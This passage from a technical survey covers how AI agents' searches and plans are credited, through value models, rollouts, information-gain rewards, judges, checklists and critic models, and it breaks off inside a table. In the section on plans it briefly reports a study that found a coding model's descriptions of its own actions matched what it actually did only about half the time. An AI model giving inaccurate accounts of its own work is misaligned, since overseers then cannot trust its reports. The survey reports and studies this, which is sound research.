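y(s) = γ max V(s′)

where s′ is any of those next states. This resembles the formula in QLASS, except that V is only the model's own estimate and no real outcome ever enters the calculation.

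The label comes with a written explanation. Suppose the model scores the calendar agent's list of search results at 0.3 and the file the agent opens next at 0.8. Without discounting, the list's new label is 0.8. The training example describes the best next action, what the agent sees after taking it, and why that state is good, and then gives the number. After training, the model writes such a prediction for any new state before scoring it. It therefore learns to judge a list of search results by what the agent can do with it, which was difficult with the general prompt in SWE-Search.

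The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B as a value model on about 1,500 examples from 50 shopping tasks. They then used it to guide an agent based on GPT-3.5 on 500 other tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The agent solved 36.6 percent of the tasks with the trained model, 26.4 percent with the same model without this training, and 40.6 percent with GPT-4o as the value model.

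The improvement shows that the prompted model's scores were more useful one step later, when the model could see more. If the model also undervalues the opened file, the training doesn't correct that error. Each round of training also moves credit back by only one step. A second round could in principle move it further, but additional rounds didn't help in the web shop because the model had difficulty predicting more than one page ahead.

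### When the program cannot go back

Rollouts and search trees both require returning to an earlier state, which SWE-Search does with git. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* explains why this is difficult for SWE-agent, which repairs software inside a Docker container. Saving and restoring the container often breaks any background processes the agent has started. Repeating the earlier actions in a new container is slow and may lead to a different state, because their results can depend on timing or on other systems.

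The researchers therefore made labels from complete attempts only. Successive versions of an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B produced 80,000 attempts at 6,500 real software issues, and each attempt scored 1 if it solved the issue and 0 if it did not. A separate 70-billion-parameter model learned action values from these attempts through temporal-difference learning. Setting λ to 0.7 worked best, better than learning from the final outcome alone (λ = 1) or from only the next estimate (λ = 0).

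The trained estimator can help the agent in two ways that don't require returning to an earlier state. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes several actions, the estimator scores them, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. The score has to be an action value because the results of the actions aren't known yet. In trajectory selection, the agent makes several independent attempts, each in a new container, and the program keeps the one whose final action has the highest score.

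| Method | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 22.8% |
| One-step lookahead with 4 proposals | 32.4% |
| Selection from 10 attempts | 37.6% |
| Both | 44.1% |

These averages come from repeated runs on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. On all 500 problems, with eight proposals per step and 15 attempts, the system solved 40.8 percent, then a record for systems based on open-weight models. The 2026 system with shared rubrics did much better with a newer model.

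The experiments with the discount factor, γ, still show how a training setting can make searches look useless. Suppose editing at once gives the calendar agent a 0.4 chance of success, while searching first gives it a 0.6 chance but takes four more steps. If γ is 0.9, the value of searching falls to 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or 0.39, and the estimator should score the immediate edit higher. If γ is 0.99, the value of searching is still 0.58. In the experiments, success rates rose and attempts became longer as γ approached 1. The researchers read the attempts and saw that the agent became less likely to skip important steps that earn no reward of their own, such as reproducing the bug or running tests.

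Choosing the highest-scoring action favours actions that the estimator overrates, and one-step lookahead raised the average scores of attempts that later failed. More proposals did not fix this weakness, and their benefit levelled off at eight. The researchers suggest retraining the estimator on the misleading attempts that this kind of guidance produces.

### A search the agent can use

With outcome-based labels, a search gets credit only if the agent succeeds more often after it. Suppose the calendar bug comes from the time zone code, and a search finds exactly the right lines. An agent that doesn't understand time zones might fail in all eight rollouts, with or without those lines. A better agent might succeed in two of eight rollouts before the search and six of eight after it. A very good agent might succeed every time, before or after the search, because it would find the lines anyway.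 The search raises the estimated value by 0.5 for the second agent and doesn't change it for the other two, although the query and its result are the same for all three.

A low label is appropriate for an estimator that will guide the first agent, which gains nothing from the search. The label is misleading if developers use the estimator with a different agent. They have good reason to do so, because weak agents can produce training data with less compute. Zhai and colleagues report that an estimator trained mainly on attempts by Phi-3-mini also improves more advanced agents. In the SWE-agent experiments, one-step lookahead raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.0 to 29.2 percent, even though GPT-4o had produced none of the training attempts. Much of what an estimator learns from one agent therefore seems to apply to others, but these success rates do not show whether scores for searches carry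 over as well as scores for edits.

An agent can also understand what it found and still fail to use it. Many of the SWE-agent attempts ended because the model's context window filled up. When the researchers restarted such attempts up to ten times, stopping once the agent submitted a repair, the Qwen agent's success rate rose from 16.2 to 22.8 percent. A search that returns several long files can therefore get a low label because it leaves too little room for the repair, though the same search might be good for an agent with a larger context window.

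A search's label depends more on a single later mistake when the program tries fewer continuations. If the agent has a 30 percent chance of success after a good search, a single continuation fails 70 percent of the time. In the trees that Lin and colleagues build, such a failure gives the search a value of zero, and the program may not try another continuation from it. Averaging over more rollouts would correct these chance errors, but it wouldn't help if the agent can't make the repair. In that case, a somewhat stronger prover could finish the rollouts, since it would succeed more often once the search had found the right lines, as long as it isn't so strong that it would find them without the search.

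Labels also go out of date as an agent improves. The SWE-agent researchers trained their estimator on attempts by several versions of their agent, so they included the version's name in the estimator's instructions. The estimator can then learn that the same search is more useful to a later version. Without the name, its scores reflect a mixture of old and new versions, and it may steer the latest version away from searches that only earlier ones couldn't use.

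## How information gathering is credited

A search that finds the right lines of code can still get a low label because the agent then fails to use them. Researchers have developed scores that measure information gathering more directly. Some measure how much a step raises the chance of a correct answer, called the step's information gain. Others are a judge's ratings, based on what the agent was looking for and what it found. Most of this work uses agents that answer factual questions by searching, because such questions have short answers that are easy to check.

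### Counting successes before and after a search

Lee, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *PRInTS*, estimate information gain with rollouts. The agent finishes the task M times from the state before a step, and mₜ₋₁ is the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer. It then finishes the task M times with the step included, which gives mₜ. The step's score is

gₜ = (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) × M/2

Suppose M is 8, and two rollouts succeed without the step and five with it. The score is (5/8 − 2/8) × 4 = 1.5. Each additional success with the step adds half a point, and scores run from −4 to 4. Apart from the scaling, the score estimates the advantage.

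Scores based on eight rollouts are noisy. In a check on 400 questions, a success rate from eight rollouts had a variance of 0.011, or a standard deviation of about 0.10. If the two rates in the formula vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.15, which is 0.6 points on the scale. A single label of +0.5 could therefore easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues reduce the effect of this noise by training on pairs of steps. They take two possible next steps from the same state, one from a successful rollout and one at random from the rest, and run eight rollouts from each. The step with the higher score becomes the preferred one, and the next pair starts from there. In the check, preferred steps averaged +1.87 and the others −1.21, a gap much larger than the noise. The researchers discard steps from which all rollouts succeed or all fail. They started with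 4,344 questions and ended with 2,294 pairs.

A model with 4 billion parameters then learns through reinforcement learning to predict the scores. It earns one reward for predicting a score close to the label and another for scoring the better step in a pair above the worse one. The second reward counts for more when the gap between the two labels is large, because those pairs are less likely to be labeled in the wrong order.

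### What the scoring model reads

The trained model scores a search before the search runs. Its input is the question, a summary of the attempt so far, the latest result, and the agent's reasoning and proposed action. The model therefore has to estimate how much a search of this kind usually helps.

The language model scoring the step is instructed to choose criteria that suit the problem, assess the step against each, and then give a score. The suggested criteria are whether the reasoning is valid and fits the earlier findings, whether the query is too general or too narrow, how informative the step is likely to be, and how the agent expresses uncertainty.

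In one example, the agent has to find out who composed a song that a rooster and a hamster perform in separate animated videos. A candidate step in which the agent says it doesn't recognise the song and proposes a search using the question's main details scores +2.0. Another, in which it names a composer from memory and submits the answer without checking, scores −2.0. Under the general prompt in SWE-Search, an agent that looked for more context received low scores. Here, looking something up earns credit, presumably because such searches tended to raise the success rate in the training data.

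The same model also writes the summary and updates it after each step. The summary lists confirmed facts, open questions, abandoned hypotheses, earlier tool calls with their main search terms, the current hypothesis and the current action. This list is useful for judging a search because it records what the agent has already looked for and what it has ruled out. The instructions also forbid the model to infer missing information, which is sensible because Zhang and Li found unsupported claims in the summaries that their own scoring model read.

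### Results with three agents

Lee and colleagues had agents propose four possible next steps at a time and take the one with the highest score.

| Agent | Alone | With PRInTS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 38.8% | 9.3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 62.9% | 66.8% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.0% | 44.0% | 4.0 |

The first two rows average results from three benchmarks of research questions, FRAMES, GAIA and WebWalkerQA, while the Gemini row covers only GAIA. Each difficulty level counts equally in these averages, however few questions it has. GAIA's hardest level has only 12 questions in this test. Gemini's accuracy there rose from 19.5 to 25.0 percent over three runs, which is only about two more correct answers but accounts for nearly half of its 4.0-point average gain. The gain for Qwen3-32B is much more reliable because accuracy rose on every benchmark and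 at every level.

Other ways of scoring steps helped Qwen3-32B less. A scoring model trained on the same data with yes-or-no labels added 1.5 points, and one that wrote a checklist of subgoals added 0.5 points. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model that rated how close the agent was to the final answer added 0.2 points. This fits the earlier evidence that visible progress is a poor standard for judging a search.

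Lee and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system, testing Qwen3-32B on FRAMES and the two easier levels of GAIA.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 47.2% |
| Last two steps instead of the summary | 44.1% |
| Full history instead of the summary | 39.5% |
| Summaries from a separate, larger model | 42.9% |
| Trained without the reward for ranking pairs | 44.2% |
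| Trained without the reward for accurate scores | 43.1% |

The summary helped a lot on average, though the last two steps alone did slightly better on FRAMES. The full history did worse than even the last step alone, so the extra context seems to have distracted the scoring model. More surprisingly, summaries from a model eight times as large were less useful. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to summarise also teaches the small model which details matter for the score.

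The system can also give too much credit to searching. On the middle level of GAIA, accuracy improved as the agent proposed more candidate steps, up to eight, but declined with 16. Lee and colleagues explain that a larger set is more likely to contain a search that looks informative, which the scoring model rates above a candidate that gives the correct answer. The agent then keeps searching until it runs out of steps. In another case, the agent correctly guessed "mice" but got a low score because it had no explicit evidence. Such caution is valuable when a wrong answer would do serious harm, but the benchmark only checks whether the answer is right.

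### The probability of the known answer

Running eight rollouts for every step takes a lot of computation. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) trains agents using a measure that requires less. Its method, IGPO, calculates the probability the agent's own model assigns to the correct answer before and after each search.

After a search returns, the program adds a fixed sentence stating that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the correct answer. The model doesn't generate this text. The program only reads off the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, where a token is a word or part of a word. It combines them as

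pₜ = exp[(1/L) Σⱼ log π(aⱼ | q, o≤ₜ, a<ⱼ)]

rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁

Here, q is the question, o≤ₜ is everything in the attempt up to step t, the aⱼ are the L tokens of the correct answer, and π is the agent's model. The reward rₜ is the information gain. Averaging over the tokens keeps long answers from scoring low just for being long. It also means pₜ is a typical probability per token. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, pₜ is 0.6, while the probability of the whole answer is 0.36.

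The more important difference from PRInTS is that pₜ measures how well the model could answer if it stopped now, while mₜ measures how often it succeeds if it continues. Suppose an agent is asked where a film's director was born. It first finds the director's name, then the birthplace. The figures below are invented.

| Point in the attempt | Successful rollouts | PRInTS score | Probability of the answer | IGPO gain |
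|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 2 of 8 | | 0.05 | |
| After finding the name | 6 of 8 | +2.0 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| After finding the birthplace | 7 of 8 | +0.5 | 0.90 | +0.80 |

Rollouts assign most of the credit to the first search because the second is easy once the agent knows the name. IGPO instead measures almost all of the gain at the second search, where the answer appears. The calendar agent has the same problem when its first search only reveals where to look next.

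IGPO deals with this by also giving each step credit for the rewards that follow. The program puts all the rewards from a group of attempts on one scale, subtracting their mean μ and dividing by their standard deviation σ. Each step then receives its own scaled reward plus those of all later steps, including the reward R for the final answer. Wang and colleagues use no discounting, so most of the intermediate probabilities cancel out. In an attempt with T steps, the credit for step t is

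Aₜ = [p_end − pₜ₋₁ + R − (T − t + 1)μ] / σ

where p_end is the probability just before the final answer. The search for the director's name therefore gets credit for the whole rise of 0.85. But a useless first search would get the same credit if the attempt had the same length and ended in the same place, because the probability after the first search doesn't appear in its formula. Its own low gain only makes its credit lower than that of the next step.

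Wang and colleagues give two examples of what the gains add. In one, a single search earns a reward for finding correct evidence, even though the final answer is wrong. In the other, the first search fails and gets a penalty, while later ones succeed. By the formula above, the failed search can still receive positive credit overall despite the penalty.

Two sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained to answer questions using Google searches. The table gives their average F1 scores over seven sets of questions. F1 here measures how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one.

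| Rewards used in training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The usual training method compares 16 attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If all 16 fail, which happens more often with a weak model, there is no difference to learn from. Information gain still distinguishes the failed attempts, which probably explains why the smaller model benefited more.

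### Changes to the measure

According to *TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026), a later version of IGPO uses the logarithm of the probability. This gives more credit to early clues. In the director example, finding the name accounts for 6 percent of the total gain in probability but 24 percent of the gain in log probability, because the probability doubled from a low starting point.

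*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) also uses log probability but calculates it with a frozen copy of the model. The agent's own probabilities can drift as the model changes during training, so the frozen copy ensures that the same evidence always gets the same reward. The agent in this study reads documents from a fixed collection and has at most three turns per question.

Dou added up the gains in each of 3,972 attempts. The total averaged 4.06 for correct answers and 2.10 for wrong ones, equivalent to making the answer about 58 times and 8 times as probable, respectively. Correct attempts had slightly more turns on average, 1.5 compared with 1.3, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Dou warns that the correlation doesn't show that higher gains cause correct answers, since the questions with high gains may have been easier. Comparing correct and wrong attempts at the same question would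 remove much of the effect of question difficulty.

Attempts that ended with an invalid output averaged 2.97, more than those with a valid but wrong answer. In some of them, the agent had probably found useful evidence but failed to present an answer in the required form. The gain measures evidence gathering separately from answering, as intended. All of these results come from one dataset, HotpotQA, and a single training run for each method.

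IGPO compares gains from all the steps in a group of attempts, which can be unfair to later steps. If the first search finds almost everything, a good second search has little left to add. In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each search only with others at the same position, as Tian and colleagues do with rubric scores. Even this comparison becomes less fair as attempts diverge. They found that the contexts of attempts at the same question had a similarity of 0.86 at the first turn but only 0.42 at the fifth. They also divide each step's accumulated gains by the square root of the number of gains in the sum, so that early steps don't get larger scores just because more steps follow them. With these and other changes, their agents did about 1.7 points better on average than those trained with existing methods.

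Mukherjee and colleagues use the gain to decide where to branch. If a search makes the correct answer less likely, the program returns to the state before the search and samples alternatives. It tends to continue from the alternatives with higher gains. The final credit comes from how the branches end, so a step gets no credit for a high gain alone.

This way of sampling makes success look more common than it is, because the program picks promising branches. Mukherjee and colleagues correct for this by giving those branches less weight. Suppose one search halved the probability of the answer and failed, while an alternative doubled it and succeeded. Their weights are in the ratio of 1/0.5 to 1/2, or 80 percent to 20 percent. If failure counts as −1 and success as +1, the state before the two searches scores −0.6, instead of the 0 that equal weights would give.

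On HotpotQA, branching at points chosen by information gain produced 51.8 percent correct answers, compared with 51.2 percent for points where the model was most uncertain and 49.0 percent for random points. Each figure comes from one training run. In the main experiments, three runs of the complete method on the same dataset had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so it is unclear whether information gain is better than uncertainty for choosing where to branch. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a similar method that is more likely to branch from states where the gain has been high.

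### Which scores need the correct answer

IGPO and these later versions need the correct answer every time they calculate a gain, so they can be used to train an agent but not to choose its searches on a new question. There, the agent has to rely on what it has learned. PRInTS needs the answer only to label its training data, and the resulting model can score searches on questions that nobody has answered. On those questions, no one can check the model's scores for errors against the correct answer.

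These methods also work best when there is one short answer. The calendar bug may have several good repairs, and a model could assign a low probability to the developers' version even if it is able to write another that works. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit open-ended tasks. Rollouts can be used when there are several correct repairs, because any of them would pass the tests.

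*InfoPO* (2026) measures how much the agent's next action depends on the feedback it has just received. It hides the feedback and compares what the agent would do with and without it. The comparison doesn't require a known correct answer, although the training also uses outcomes. The measure is close to Howard's idea that information has value only if it changes a decision, but it doesn't check whether the new decision is better, so a misleading search result can score as high as a helpful one.

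### Asking what a search sought and found

A judge can detect that an agent has repeated a search even if the judge doesn't know the correct answer. *Fathom-DeepResearch* labels tool calls for exploration and redundancy, and a search can earn some credit for exploration even if the attempt fails. A developer using such labels has to decide how much credit to give exploration. If each exploratory search earned 0.1 and a correct answer earned 1, an agent that failed after 12 exploratory searches would score 1.2, more than the 1.1 for an agent that succeeded after one.

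*Necessary Tool-Evidence Paths* scores seeking evidence separately from using it. If an agent finds the time zone code but can't repair it, a label based only on the outcome would be 0 for both the search and the edit. Separate scores can give the search 1 and the use of its result 0, so training can keep the search and try to correct the edit.

*SmartSearch* scores the queries that the agent writes. This is reasonable because the agent controls its queries, while the results also depend on the search engine and on what is available. But a query can look sensible and still have little chance of finding anything, and a judge that sees only its wording may not detect that.

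Judging a search by what it found is easier if someone has already listed the relevant evidence. Mukherjee and colleagues describe StepSearch, a training method that rewards a search for retrieving more of the known supporting evidence and penalises repeated retrieval. Such a method would give credit for finding the director's name, even if the model still couldn't name the birthplace. Wang and colleagues object that preparing the evidence takes a lot of work and can introduce the annotators' biases. The list may also omit sources that would have served just as well.

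### A search that rules out a hypothesis

Suppose the calendar bug is equally likely to be in any of three places, and the agent can check one before choosing which to edit. It checks the date-formatting function and finds nothing wrong. Two places remain, so the agent's chance of success is now 1/2.

Whether rollouts give this search a positive or a negative score depends on what the agent would otherwise have done.

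| Without this search, the agent would | Chance before | Chance after | PRInTS score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit one of the three places at random | 1/3 | 1/2 | +0.67 |
| Check one of the three places at random, then edit | 2/3 | 1/2 | −0.67 |

In the second row, the agent was already going to search and had a one in three chance of finding the bug directly, so only ruling out a place is a disappointing result. The score accurately measures where the agent now stands, but it does not show that looking was a mistake.

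Scoring a search by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer gives little credit for ruling out one of many possibilities. Ruling out one of three equally likely answers raises that probability from 0.33 to 0.50, but ruling out one of 100 raises it only from 0.0100 to 0.0101. An agent may have to eliminate many answers before any single search earns noticeable credit.

PRInTS includes a real example of a search that tests a doubtful assumption. The agent had to name the city where the director of a 2020 documentary took part in an event in July 1965. It suspected that the director, Alex Winter, had not been born by then. In one candidate step, the agent looked up his date of birth, which raised the success rate from 0.50 to 0.875 and scored +1.5. In another, it assumed that the question was wrong and searched for the premiere of a different film, which lowered the success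 rate to zero and scored −2.0. Winter was born in London in July 1965, so the event was presumably his own birth. The first search may therefore have scored well both because it tested the assumption and because it found the answer.

A judge can directly credit a search that rules out a possibility, if the judge's instructions allow it. A judge that credits only evidence supporting the answer would give that search no credit. *Agent-Editing World Model* has a label for exploratory steps, and AgentProcessBench has a neutral label, so a judge doesn't have to call every step helpful or harmful. The judge also needs information about which possibilities were still plausible, since an agent could otherwise earn credit by ruling out implausible ones. PRInTS's summaries help with this because they list open questions and abandoned hypotheses.

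### A repeated search

In one of Dou's examples, the agent was asked what government position a certain actress held. It read a document that identified her only as an actress, then read the same document again "for more details". It was limited to three turns, so it then had to answer, and it said "Actress".

The second reading added no new text, so it should hardly have changed the probability of the correct answer, and its information gain would be about zero. Rollouts would probably give it a negative score, because it used up the agent's last chance to open a different document. IGPO's score wouldn't reflect that loss, because it is based on how likely the model is to answer correctly right away.

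In training, a step that gains nothing is still penalized if most steps have positive gains, but credit for later rewards can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the average reward is 0.2, a repeated search gains nothing, the next search gains 0.4, and the final answer earns 1. The average is subtracted from each reward, so before scaling, the repeated search gets −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.8 = +0.8, only slightly less than the useful search's 0.2 + 0.8 = +1.0. Training would therefore make the agent more likely to repeat a search.

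A judge with a redundancy label can give the repeated search a low score regardless of what follows. To do this, it needs a record of the earlier searches and must recognise the same query in different words. But the same query may return something new if the calendar agent has changed the code since its last search. Rollouts and information gain would credit that search if it helped, while a judge that only compares queries would count it as redundant.

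### A lucky hit from a poor query

Suppose the calendar agent searches for "calendar", which matches half the code, and the first result happens to be the faulty function. The search is very useful on this bug. If the search tool always returns results in the same order, every rollout that includes the query will find the function, so running more rollouts would still give the search a high score.

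The luck is visible only when results are compared across different bugs. If such a query raises the chance of success by 0.6 on one bug in ten and does nothing on the others, it is worth 0.06 on average. A specific query that does the same on half of the bugs is worth 0.30. PRInTS can learn this difference because its scoring model is trained on many queries and must score each one before its result is known. IGPO rewards a lucky hit in full, so the agent learns to prefer specific queries only if it trains on enough questions for the luck to average out.

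A judge given only the query would give it a low score. A judge also given the result may score the query too high, because a search is easy to justify once it has found the right function. If the judge scored the query and the result separately, a program could use the first score to train the agent to write better queries and the second to decide whether to continue from the result.

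## How plans are credited

A judge can score a search's query and results separately, but a plan has only its wording to score. Writing a plan doesn't change the code or give the agent new information, so a plan helps only if it leads the agent to act differently and do better as a result. If the calendar agent writes that it will look at the time zone code next, but it would have looked there anyway, the plan may be sound and still add nothing.

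A judge can read a search result straight away, but the evidence about a plan arrives over many later steps, mixed with the effects of everything else the agent does. Plans should still be easier to score than searches in one respect, because no lucky or unlucky result comes between the decision and the next state. However, the agent may not follow its plan at all. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, compared what coding agents wrote about their actions with what they did. Claude 4's descriptions had a precision of 0.50, so roughly half of the actions they mentioned matched the attempt. Shuffled descriptions did about as well, at 0.54. Claude 3.5's descriptions were more reliable, with a precision of 0.86 compared with 0.73 for shuffled ones.

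### Thorough plans and useful plans

A judge that scores a plan as soon as the agent has written it can check little besides what the text covers. SWE-Search's plan prompt, for example, bases the score on completeness and efficiency. Suppose the calendar agent writes a 12-step plan to reproduce the bug, review related files, handle edge cases and update the documentation. This plan would suit almost any bug. A one-line plan to check the time zone conversion before editing looks less complete, but it may be the only one of the two that changes what the agent does.

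Oderinwale's study contains some evidence that plans are hard to judge by their wording. For each of 289 attempts, a program found the most similar other attempt and predicted the same outcome, success or failure. Matching attempts by the structure of the agents' actions gave an F1 score of 0.35. Matching them by the agents' descriptions of their plans gave 0.16, no better than matching at random (0.13 to 0.24). But the test measured how similar the plans were, and a judge that can also read the code might do better.

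### Running the task with and without the plan

As with a search, rollouts can score a plan by the difference between the agent's success rates with and without it. The score shows whether the plan is better than the agent's usual one if the agent may write a new plan instead, or better than none if the program stops it from planning. In the comparison with no plan, the agent might do better with the plan because it has more text to work from. Giving it an equally long plan for a different bug would test for that.

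Small effects also take many rollouts to detect. If a plan raises the chance of success from 0.45 to 0.55, it takes about 200 rollouts with the plan and 200 without it to bring the standard error down to half the size of the effect. Rollouts are not an option for some tasks. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that tries eight times to book a flight and ends up with nonrefundable tickets.

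### Comparing the next actions

*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids rollouts by training a model to estimate the action value of a tool call. The agent proposes three calls, the model scores each one, and the agent makes the highest-scoring call.

In one example, a student asks an agent to complete unfinished quizzes on Canvas, a teaching website. The agent has to start a quiz attempt before it can see the questions. Without guidance, it tried to list the questions immediately, and the later steps failed. The trained model scored starting an attempt at 0.61 and listing the questions at 0.20. Starting an attempt earns credit even though it answers no questions, because the rest of the task depends on it.

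Past attempts show only what happened after the call the agent made, so Li and colleagues train the model on pairs of possible calls from the same or similar contexts. Some labels come from success rates in past attempts, some from a language model's predictions of how the task would continue after each call, and the rest from a simulator. The simulator gives each tool a random chance of working, drawn around roughly the same success rate for every tool, and each move between tools a random reliability, drawn around how often agents made that move in the past. The value of a sequence is the product of these numbers, so common sequences tend to get higher values than rare ones, whether or not they succeeded more often. Even so, removing the simulator's pairs lowered the average success rate from 49.7 to 38.6 percent, a larger drop than from removing either of the other sources.

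The 49.7 percent is an average over three benchmarks and two agent models, 9.9 points higher than the average for the best competing method in each setting. GPT-4o judged whether the agents had succeeded, and partly completed tasks counted as successes. Li and colleagues used the scores both to guide the agent and to train it. Success fell to 43.7 percent when the scores no longer guided the agent's choices during training, and to 44.4 percent when they were removed from the training reward.

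The system doesn't score plans, but a developer could use it to score one by comparing the agent's next action after planning with the action it would have taken without the plan. The scoring model reads the request, the earlier calls and their outputs, but not the plan, so the plan's wording can't influence the score. However, this method credits the plan only for its effect on one action. The estimates are also least accurate on long tasks, where plans probably matter most. The correlation between predicted and observed differences in value was 0.90 on a benchmark with about three calls per task, but only 0.31 on one with about 13.

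### Checking progress against subgoals

Web-Shepherd, the model that Kim and colleagues trained, scores web agents against a checklist. It first turns the user's instruction into a few subgoals. For each action, it then writes feedback and judges whether each subgoal is complete ("Yes"), partly complete ("In Progress") or neither ("No"). With L subgoals, the score is

r = (1/L) Σ [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

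where P is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. If one of four subgoals is certainly complete and another is certainly in progress, the score is (1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. The subgoals are deliberately broad. For instance, a checklist has one item for filtering the results instead of one for each filter, so the agent can apply the filters in any order.

The researchers tested whether the model could pick an expert's action over four wrong ones at every step of a task. A version with 8 billion parameters did so on 17 of 20 WebArena tasks. GPT-4o-mini did so on three tasks with a checklist and one without.

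Kim and colleagues then used the scores to guide a GPT-4o-mini agent, which proposed five actions at a time and took the highest-scoring one. On 165 tasks, the success rate rose from 23.6 to 34.5 percent. When GPT-4o-mini also did the scoring, the rate was 24.2 percent with a checklist and 15.8 percent without one. The checklist therefore helped, but most of the gain came from training the scoring model. In another experiment, the agent revised any action that scored lower than the one before it, which raised its success rate to 27.9 percent. They did not train an agent on the scores.

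A plan completes no subgoals, so a strict judge would leave the score unchanged. A lenient judge might mark every subgoal that the plan mentions as "In Progress". If the plan mentions all four, the score rises to 0.5, the same as for completing two. This again favours the plan that mentions the most subgoals.

The checklist can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that some checklists required a filter that the website didn't have, so an agent that sensibly planned to do without it would lose points. The model also gave a low score to scrolling down a page when the information the agent needed was on the next screen.

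### Points for the order of work

Oderinwale's scheme ignores what the agent writes and gives points for the order in which it does things.

| What the agent does | Points |
|---|---|
| Searches or reads at least twice before its first edit | +0.10 |
| Makes an edit | +0.15 |
| Runs a test within five steps of an edit | +0.25 |
| Submits its work | +0.10 |
| Runs a test before its first edit | +0.10 |
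| Makes five edits in a row | −0.15 |
| Makes its first edit without searching or reading | −0.05 |

The maximum score is 0.70. Oderinwale computed the scores for existing attempts by nine agents but did not use them to guide or train an agent. Agentless, a fixed procedure running on Claude 3.5, had the highest average score, 0.600, and repaired 40.7 percent of its bugs. Claude 4 averaged only 0.345 but had the highest repair rate, 59.0 percent. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between score and repair rate is about 0.12, so the scores are almost no use for judging which agent is better.

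Claude 4 lost most of its points because the program found no tests soon after the model's edits. The model may have run tests through general shell commands that the program didn't recognise. Scores also depend heavily on the rules. Under a second pair of schemes, Claude 4 scored 0.200 when the points favoured testing between edits and 0.692 when they favoured submitting straight after an edit. Oderinwale presents the main scheme as an illustration and calls the point values "relatively arbitrary".

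A plan can earn points under this scheme only by changing the order of the agent's work, so its length and correctness don't affect its score. For example, the calendar agent earns 0.10 for two searches whether it is looking for the colour theme or the time zone code.

### Advice from a second model

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives part of the planning to a small critic model. Every 5 or 10 steps, the critic reads a coding agent's attempt and checks it for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating steps or misunderstanding the problem. It then says whether the agent is on track and adds a sentence or two of guidance, but gives no numerical score. Its instructions forbid it to write code or commands. The agent itself is not trained.

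The critics learned from critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. The smaller critic, with 4 billion parameters, then had a second round of training, in which it wrote ten critiques at a time and a judge chose the best and worst based on whether the guidance was correct and clear. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs each agent fixed with and without this critic.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
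|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% |

The largest gain was 16.0 points, for GLM-4.7-Flash with the 8-billion-parameter critic. Each figure with a critic is the better of the 5-step and 10-step results, which makes the critics look slightly better than they are. The runs with and without a critic share all steps up to the first advice, so the experiment is similar to comparing rollouts with and without a plan, except that it measures the combined effect of all the advice.

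The advice helped agents find the right part of the code. The share of GPT-OSS-120B's attempts that edited at least one correct file rose from 57.4 to 75.8 percent. Some agents also became much more likely to submit a patch. GLM-4.7-Flash did so in 36.0 percent of its attempts without a critic and 79.2 percent with one, probably in part because the critic recommends submitting when steps are running out. But with GPT-OSS-20B, the untrained critic raised the submission rate to 98.8 percent, almost as much as the trained one did, and led to less than half as many repairs. Shorter attempts also reduced Qwen3-Next-80B's cost per bug from $0.08 to $0.03, including the cost of the 8-billion-parameter critic.

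Poor advice from the untrained critic lowered GPT-OSS-120B's repair rate by 3.6 points. Gandhi and colleagues examined the larger critic before training and found that 330 of the 354 errors it reported were failures to check the work, for which it usually advised running the test script. That advice sounds reasonable for almost any bug. In one case, the critic recommended a test that the agent had not set up, and the agent stopped correcting its own mistakes and submitted a corrupted file.

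The second round of training suggests that a judge can recognise good critiques to some extent. The judge compared critiques without knowing which would lead to a repair, but training on its choices raised the repair rate for all six agents, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. It judged the critiques in the context of the attempt, which may be why this worked better than comparing plan descriptions alone.

When advice is very specific, the agent can copy the repair from it. Qwen3-32B repaired 40.6 percent of the bugs when Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the critic, could recommend exact actions, compared with 26.8 percent when the advice had to stay general. But in 23 of 50 attempts that the researchers examined, the agent had copied more than 30 percent of its final patch from the critic. With general advice, this happened in one of 50. If a plan contains the repair, comparing rollouts with and without the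 plan mostly measures the quality of the code in it.

### One plan, four scores

Suppose the calendar agent has searched for the date-formatting function, read it and found nothing wrong. It then writes this plan: "Find the time zone conversion. Write a test for a late-evening appointment and run it. Correct the conversion, then run all the tests." A second plan is the same but names the printing code instead of the time zone conversion. The bug is in the time zone conversion. The rollout results and action values below are invented.

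| Way of scoring | Correct plan | Plan with the wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (3 of 8 succeed without a plan, 6 of 8 with the correct one, 2 of 8 with the wrong one) | +0.38 | −0.13 |
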